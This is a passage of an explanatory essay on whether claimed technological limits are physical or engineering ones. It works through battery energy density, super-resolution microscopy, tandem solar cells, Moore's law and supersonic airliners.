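Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* describes another predicted limit that did not hold. In the early 2000s, a common industry graph showed the share of working chips falling with each new generation. Five generations later, that share was still good because manufacturers had added layers more slowly than expected and made fewer defects in each one. The article also notes that new generations of chips tended to enter production ahead of the roadmap.

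*Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) quotes Paolo Gargini, who chaired the international roadmap, as concluding from this history that fundamental limits do exist, but that people who predict engineering limits "have always been proven wrong by the right improvements". "Always" is too strong, because the paper's first example of such an improvement, the reduction in supply voltage, had largely stopped by the mid-2000s.

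### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People who argue about whether long-range forecasting works often choose examples that suit their case. Open Philanthropy observes that proponents list predictions that came true and skeptics list predictions that failed.

Claimed limits that fell are much more memorable than those that held. Newcomb's mistake about aeroplanes is famous, while few people have heard that he was right about vacuum balloons. In an invented example, 70 out of 100 claimed limits hold and 30 fall. If writers retell half of the failures but only one in 14 of the successes, readers will hear about 15 failures and 5 successes. Three quarters of the limits they know about will have fallen, although most limits held.

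The bias gets worse over time because the list of failed limits can only grow. A claimed limit stays disproved once a better device exceeds it, and a limit that has held so far might still fall.

The famous cases do not show that limits always fall, or what percentage of them do. The cases in the table are also unrepresentative, since people tend to document a forecast well when it mattered or went wrong. They are more useful for showing how limits fail than how often they do.

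### A test for a claimed limit

The cases suggest checking a claimed limit in this order:

1. Name the exact quantity. Clock speed levelled off while the number of operations per second kept rising.
2. Derive the limit from the law of nature. If the claimed number does not come out, find out what else went into it.
3. List the assumptions, including obvious ones such as air between the lens and the wafer.
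4. For each assumption, ask who could change it and at what cost. Include people in other fields.
5. Measure the headroom and convert it into years at the recent pace.
6. Look for the next constraint. List what else the trend depends on, such as voltage, heat or price, and check how much of each is left.
7. Give a probability and a range of dates.

The sixth step is the hardest because the constraint may still be unknown. Markov suggests that the engineering difficulties of a new technology may be signs of an unknown limit.

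### The test applied to lithium-ion batteries

Suppose a forecaster claims that physics limits lithium-ion batteries to 350 watt-hours per kilogram.

The claim about battery energy per kilogram is most useful if it refers to single cells in mass-produced cars. A car's battery pack stores less energy per kilogram than the cells inside it because the casing and cooling system add weight, and cells for drones can have a shorter life than cells for cars.

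The energy a cell stores is its charge multiplied by its voltage. Each lithium ion that crosses the cell sends one electron through the circuit, so a mole of lithium (about 6 × 10²³ ions) delivers 26.8 ampere-hours, or 99 watt-hours at 3.7 volts. A common type of cell needs 98 grams of lithium nickel oxide in one electrode and 72 grams of graphite in the other to store that much lithium. Together they weigh 170 grams, so the theoretical maximum is about 585 watt-hours per kilogram.

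Real cells store less, because the electrolyte, metal foils and casing add weight but no energy, and because removing all the lithium from the nickel oxide would damage it. If these losses leave 60 per cent of the theoretical figure, the result is 350. The claim therefore assumes graphite, nickel oxide and a 60 per cent share. Changing only the graphite gives:

| Material in place of graphite | Theoretical maximum (watt-hours per kilogram) | At 60 per cent |
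|---|---|---|
| None (graphite cell) | 585 | 350 |
| Silicon | 870 | 520 |
| Lithium metal | 1,040 | 625 |

Battery makers can already replace the graphite. Silicon holds almost ten times as much lithium per gram, but it swells to nearly four times its volume when full, which can crack it. The American company Amprius has sold silicon cells that store 450 watt-hours per kilogram since 2022, mainly for drones and other aircraft, whose makers will pay more to save weight. Lithium metal is harder to use, because it can grow needles that short-circuit the cell.

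The limit of 350 watt-hours per kilogram is therefore an engineering limit, and silicon cells have already passed it in uses other than cars. The physical limit is far higher. Lithium releases the most energy when it reacts with fluorine, and a battery using that reaction could in theory store 6,300 watt-hours per kilogram, though nobody knows how to make a practical rechargeable one.

Sony's first commercial lithium-ion cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991. The best cells in mass-produced cars now store nearly 300, an increase of almost 4 per cent a year. At that rate, car cells would reach 350 in about four years and the silicon figure of 520 in about 14.

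Price is likely to be the next constraint. Cells with iron phosphate instead of nickel oxide store roughly a third less energy per kilogram, but they are cheaper and last longer. By 2024 they made up nearly half of the electric-car battery market. Many carmakers may decide that a denser cell is not worth its cost.

A reasonable forecast is about an 80 per cent chance that a car model that sells at least 100,000 units a year will use cells above 350 watt-hours per kilogram by 2040, most likely between 2030 and 2036. Extending the trend alone gives about 2030, and the later dates allow for the time it takes to make silicon or lithium-metal cells cheap and durable. Most of the remaining 20 per cent is the chance that carmakers will keep choosing cheaper cells.

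## Why people disagree afterwards about what the limit was

People still argue about whether a claimed limit was physical after a technology has passed it or stopped short of it, even though anyone can check the record. They often disagree because they use the same words for different quantities or compare what happened with different hypothetical alternatives.

### Broken or bypassed

In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how fine a detail a light microscope can show. Two points merge into one blur if they are closer together than

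d = λ / (2 × NA).

The formula and the meaning of its symbols are the same as for the finest pitch a single exposure can print in lithography. For visible light the distance is about 200 to 350 nanometres. A common gut bacterium is only about 1,000 nanometres long, so biologists could see its outline but little of what was inside.

Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and W. E. Moerner won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work that led to light microscopes with resolution at least ten times finer. Writers disagreed about whether Abbe's limit still held. Science News Explores' *Nobel goes for creating the 'nanoscope'* (2014) reported that the limit "held until very recently", when the three scientists broke through it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy* (2014) concluded that the limit "has been removed". Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers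 of superresolution microscopy* (2014) stated that "Abbe's diffraction limit still holds."

The new microscopes use fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and glow in another. Biologists attach them to the parts of a cell they want to see. If all the molecules in a spot 200 nanometres wide glow at once, their images overlap and the detail is lost.

Hell's method uses two laser beams. The first excites all the molecules in the spot. The second is shaped like a ring with a dark centre, and it makes the molecules under the ring release their energy early, so that only those near the centre glow in the usual way. The microscope scans this small glowing region across the cell. Its width is about

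d = λ / (2 × NA × √(1 + I/Iₛ)),

where I is the peak intensity of the ring and Iₛ is a threshold that depends on the dye. If I is 99 times the threshold, the glowing region is a tenth as wide as Abbe's limit, and at about 10,000 times it is a hundredth as wide. The formula has no minimum. Very intense light can damage living tissue, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that this is not "a hard physical limit" and that other ways of switching molecules off need less light.

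Betzig's method switches on a few molecules at a time, so far apart that their blurs do not overlap. The microscope can then locate the centre of each blur with a precision √N times finer than Abbe's limit, where N is the number of photons detected from the molecule, so 100 photons give a tenfold improvement. It records these molecules, bleaches them and switches on another few. Showing details of 20 nanometres requires the molecules in the sample to be no more than 10 nanometres apart. A spot 200 nanometres across then contains about 300 of them, and recording them one by one takes about 300 rounds. In 2006, Betzig and colleagues published images of cells with a resolution of 10 nanometres.

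Both methods keep the molecules in a spot from all glowing at the same time, much as chipmakers print denser patterns in several exposures. Neither method focuses light more tightly than Abbe's limit allows, so his limit on focusing light still stands. But the claim that a light microscope can never show anything smaller than 0.2 micrometres is false, because it assumed that the molecules all glow together. The Nobel Foundation's *How the optical microscope became a nanoscope* (2014) describes this most accurately when it says that the winners "bypassed a presumed scientific limitation".

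The difference also mattered in practice. Hell published his idea in 1994, but according to Physics Today he had to convince people that it could work, and funders rejected his first few applications. He had no results until about 1999. A reviewer who thought Abbe had set a limit on microscopes had a good reason to turn him down, but one who knew what the formula assumed would have asked whether anyone could switch the molecules off.

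People disagree in a similar way about the limit for solar cells. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest possible efficiency of a cell with a single junction, the boundary that separates electric charges. The cell's material absorbs only photons above a certain energy, called its band gap, and turns at most that much of each photon's energy into electricity. A material with a small gap wastes most of the energy of blue light as heat, while one with a large gap lets red light pass through. A gap of about 1.34 electronvolts is the best compromise and lets a cell convert at most 33.7 per cent of the energy in ordinary sunlight. The calculation also assumes unconcentrated sunlight, a cell near room temperature and at most one electron freed by each photon.

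A tandem cell has two junctions with different band gaps. In the most promising kind, a layer of perovskite, a crystal that is cheap to make, absorbs the high-energy photons, and silicon underneath absorbs many of the others. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives a theoretical limit of up to 43 per cent for such cells. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 34.85 per cent in 2025 and 35.5 per cent in July 2026.

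pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell* described that result as the first certified efficiency above the Shockley-Queisser limit. Even the date is doubtful, since pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026) lists a LONGi cell at 33.9 per cent in November 2023. The "barrier" in that headline is just the new record, because no theory puts a limit at 35.5 per cent.

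The tandem cells exceed 33.7 per cent, but Shockley and Queisser's limit applies to single-junction cells, and none of those has exceeded it. LONGi's best single-junction silicon cell converts 28.13 per cent, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). An additional loss in silicon lowers its ceiling to about 29.4 per cent, so that cell's efficiency can rise by less than 5 per cent of its current value. The limit is real and close for a manufacturer that makes only silicon cells, but it is an engineering limit for someone forecasting the efficiency of solar panels in general.

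### Names that change their meaning

Whether optical lithography has ended depends on what counts as optical. Henderson defined optical lithography as printing with visible light and treated X-rays as a separate technology. That definition was already loose, because the machines she studied used ultraviolet lamps. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which is near the border between ultraviolet and X-rays. Researchers called this method soft X-ray projection lithography until the early 1990s, when they renamed it extreme ultraviolet lithography.

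If extreme ultraviolet light counts as X-rays, as Pease thought it should, the experts of 1977 were right that X-rays would replace light for the finest patterns, but thirty years too early. If it counts as optical, because mirrors project a reduced image of the mask just as lenses do, X-rays have still not replaced light. The forecast of 1.44 micrometres was wrong either way, because machines with 193-nanometre light were printing lines almost forty times finer before any factory used extreme ultraviolet light.

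The names of chip generations cause a different confusion. Until the 1990s, a generation's name roughly matched the size of its smallest features, but a "2 nm" chip has no important feature of that size. A 2021 industry roadmap projected that chips of about that generation would have transistor gates 45 nanometres apart and their closest wires 20 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre, which makes the wires about 10 nanometres wide. Someone who took the name literally would wrongly think that chipmakers had gone below the 6-nanometre limit for a single exposure on the best machines.

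The name also makes atomic size look like a closer limit than it is. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nanometres. If each generation shrinks everything to 0.7 of its previous size, a 2-nanometre feature would shrink to that size in less than four generations. Wires 20 nanometres apart would take ten generations, although other problems would stop the shrinking first.

People who argue over whether Moore's law is dead use the name for several different quantities. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared it dead, and Gelsinger, by then the chief executive of Intel, said within days that it was alive and well. Huang meant that chips no longer gave twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. Gelsinger was counting transistors, and he expected a package, which can contain several chips, to go from about 100 billion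 of them to a trillion by 2030, or one doubling about every 2.4 years.

Nvidia's own products give some support to both:

| Product | Year | Transistors per package (billions) | Chips per package | Transistors per chip (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 2 | 104 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 2 | 168 |

The number of transistors per package doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the number per chip took almost four years to double. All of these chips are close to the largest size that a lithography machine can expose at once, so the last column also roughly indicates density.

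According to figures that Milind Shah of Google presented in December 2023, the cost of a transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which went into production in 2011. TSMC says that its 2-nanometre generation, in production since late 2025, fits at least 15 per cent more transistors into a typical chip than the previous one. According to press reports, a finished wafer costs about $30,000, up from about $20,000. On those figures, each transistor costs about 30 per cent more than in the previous generation, though prices usually fall as a process matures.

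Moore's 1965 article supports Huang more than the usual short version of the law does. Moore tracked the number of components on a chip at which each component cost the least, so falling cost was part of the trend from the start. Cost per component has stopped falling for the most advanced chips, while the number of components per package keeps growing. A forecast that mentions only Moore's law could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on whether the person checking it looks at cost or component count.

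### Limits that nobody tested

If every firm abandons a technology because it expects a limit, nobody finds out where the limit was. The 1977 lithography forecast is famous because some firms kept improving their lenses. Henderson asks how the history would read if X-rays or electron beams had taken over "on schedule". Historians would have seen machines using shorter and shorter wavelengths, then a change of technology where the resolution formula seemed to make one necessary. Physics would have seemed to explain the change, and nobody would have had a reason to suspect the assumption about depth of focus.

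The move from propellers to jet engines may be a real example of such a history. Henderson cites the historian Edward Constant, who described how aerospace engineers used basic physics to predict the limits of piston engines. A propeller loses efficiency when its tips approach the speed of sound, and engineers developed jets partly for this reason. In 1939 a piston-engined aircraft set a speed record of 755 km/h. Fifty years later, a rebuilt wartime fighter raised the record for such aircraft to 850 km/h, only 13 per cent more. A jet had passed 1,000 km/h in 1947. This suggests that the engineers were right, but it is weak evidence, because governments stopped paying for faster piston-engined aircraft in the 1940s and the later records were set by air racers with little money.

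Henderson calls limits partly socially constructed, meaning that people's beliefs and choices help determine them. The achievable resolution depended on how much depth of focus chipmakers decided they needed and how hard lens makers decided to work on larger lenses. Belief in a fixed limit influenced those decisions, because firms used it to choose where to invest.

A physicist could reply that the laws of physics have not changed. A single exposure in air with light of 240 nanometres wavelength could not print dense lines narrower than 60 nanometres in 1977 and still cannot. Better lenses and flatter wafers only brought chipmakers closer to that limit. On this view, the experts got a number wrong, and calling the limit socially constructed makes an ordinary mistake sound like a fact about nature.

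The reply is correct about the floor, but Henderson does not deny it. She objects only to treating the laws of physics as the whole explanation. Much of the disagreement disappears if one side uses "limit" to mean the floor and the other uses it to mean the best that firms will achieve. The two sides still disagree about whether beliefs about a limit can change how far a technology gets.

Lithography is poor evidence for this claim, because the belief in a limit did not come true. Nikon and Canon improved their lenses despite IBM's spending on X-rays. Disk drives are better evidence, since some firms kept improving ferrite heads well past the density at which others had given them up. Such comparisons are possible only when firms disagree. If they all believe in the same false limit, the record looks the same as if the limit were real. For example, nobody yet knows how efficient reversible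 chips could be, partly because so few companies have tried to build them.

### Physics or money

From 1976 to 2003, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. It flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, compared with eight for an ordinary airliner. No airline has offered supersonic flights since.

Physics makes supersonic flight expensive. An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns its own pressure waves, which pile up into shock waves. Embry-Riddle's *Supersonic Flight Vehicles* explains that air irreversibly loses energy as it passes through a shock wave, and that this loss creates extra drag on the aircraft. According to the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a supersonic airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of at most about 9, compared with about 20 for an ordinary airliner, and careful design can reduce the shock-wave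 losses but not eliminate them. Both kinds of airliner have about equally efficient engines.

The fuel needed follows from a formula much like the rocket equation:

range = (η × h / g) × (lift/drag) × ln(m₀/m₁).

Here η is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, h is the energy in a kilogram of fuel (about 43 million joules), g is the acceleration due to gravity, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses at the start and end of the flight. Suppose η is 40 per cent and the flight is 5,600 km, roughly the distance from London to New York. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, fuel makes up 15 per cent of the starting mass. With a ratio of 9, it makes up 30 per cent. For each ton that arrives, the supersonic aircraft burns about 2.5 times as much fuel.

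The difference per passenger is larger, because a slender supersonic aircraft seats few people for its weight. Figures from ASCENT (2018), a US research programme on aviation, imply that Concorde used five to seven times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary single-aisle airliner, and that a supersonic aircraft built with current technology would use three to five times as much.

Supporters and critics of reviving supersonic airliners quote very different fuel figures. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2018), a research organisation, estimated that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as a subsonic one. Its later study of two other designs put the figure at seven to nine times. Boom Supersonic, an American company developing a 65-seat airliner called Overture, estimates two to three times as much in *Supersonic Air Travel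 Fuel Consumption* (2022).

Most of the gap comes from which airliner seat is used for comparison. Boom Supersonic compares Overture with business and first class because it says its own cabin will be similar. By Boom's figures, a premium seat on an ordinary airliner accounts for 0.037 gallons of fuel per mile, and an average seat for 0.014. Converting Boom's estimate to average seats multiplies it by 2.6, so Overture would use about five to eight times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary airliner. The two sides therefore nearly agree about the aircraft's fuel use but disagree about who will fly in it. If it attracts people who now fly business class, Boom's comparison is fair. ICCT's 2018 study also made a comparison with business-class passengers and found three times the fuel use in the best case.

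None of these figures is a ceiling on speed. Heat sets a rough ceiling for aluminium aircraft. The air next to the skin can reach about T × (1 + 0.2M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In air at −56°C, this gives about 135°C at Concorde's top speed and 335°C at three times the speed of sound. Ordinary aluminium alloys soften at these temperatures, so Concorde needed special ones. But the SR-71, a spy plane made largely of titanium, first flew in 1964 and cruised at more than three times the speed of sound.

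Armed forces still fly supersonic aircraft, which face the same drag and heat as a supersonic airliner would. This is good evidence that supersonic passenger flights stopped because of their cost and what the public would accept. Concorde covered its costs only on North Atlantic routes, according to Embry-Riddle. In 2001 the US National Academies estimated that a large, fast supersonic airliner would need improvements of about 15 per cent in each of four characteristics that determine its costs, including lift-to-drag ratio and empty weight. Those improvements would take a lot of engineering, but no physical law prevents them.

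The other reason was noise, since the shock waves reach the ground as a sonic boom. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes how the US government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over six months in 1964 to find out what people would tolerate. Congress cancelled the funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land.

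A NASA paper traces most of the problems of supersonic airliners to shock waves, but attributes the cancellation of the American programme to rising fuel costs, concern for the environment and a general dislike of technology at the time. Both explanations can be right, because shock waves made supersonic flight noisy and expensive, and people then decided it was not worth having.

In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit on noise, and it aims to finish the new rules by mid-2027. The proposal would limit the boom's pressure at ground level to 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Concorde's boom was more than 15 times as strong.

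One way to meet the limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air at cruising altitude and 340 near the ground, so the warmer air below bends the boom upwards. In still air, the boom never reaches the ground if the aircraft flies at less than about 1.15 times the speed of sound at its altitude. Boom's small test aircraft has flown this way. But that top speed is only about a third faster than an ordinary airliner's, whereas Overture should fly twice as fast as an airliner over the sea. NASA is testing an aircraft shaped to make a quieter boom at higher speeds.

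The economics remain doubtful. In *CAEP ISG Update on Understanding of Potential Impacts of Supersonic Aircraft*, Eastham, Wuebbles and colleagues (2025) call commercial supersonic aircraft technically feasible but question whether enough passengers would pay the higher fares. Boom wants Overture to run on sustainable fuel. If that fuel were kerosene made with electricity, the fuel bill would be 25 times that of an ordinary airliner on fossil fuel, according to ICCT's *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035* (2022). Boom raised $300 million in 2025 and plans to fund the rest of Overture's development partly by selling power turbines to an AI company (*Boom Year in Review 2025*, 2025).

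The new rules would partly test why supersonic flights stopped. If airlines start flying supersonic over land once the ban ends, the ban was probably a large part of the reason. If a quiet enough aircraft is for sale and airlines still do not buy it, fuel and fares are the more likely explanation. A large fall in fuel prices would test that explanation, because it would make the flights cheaper without changing the drag.
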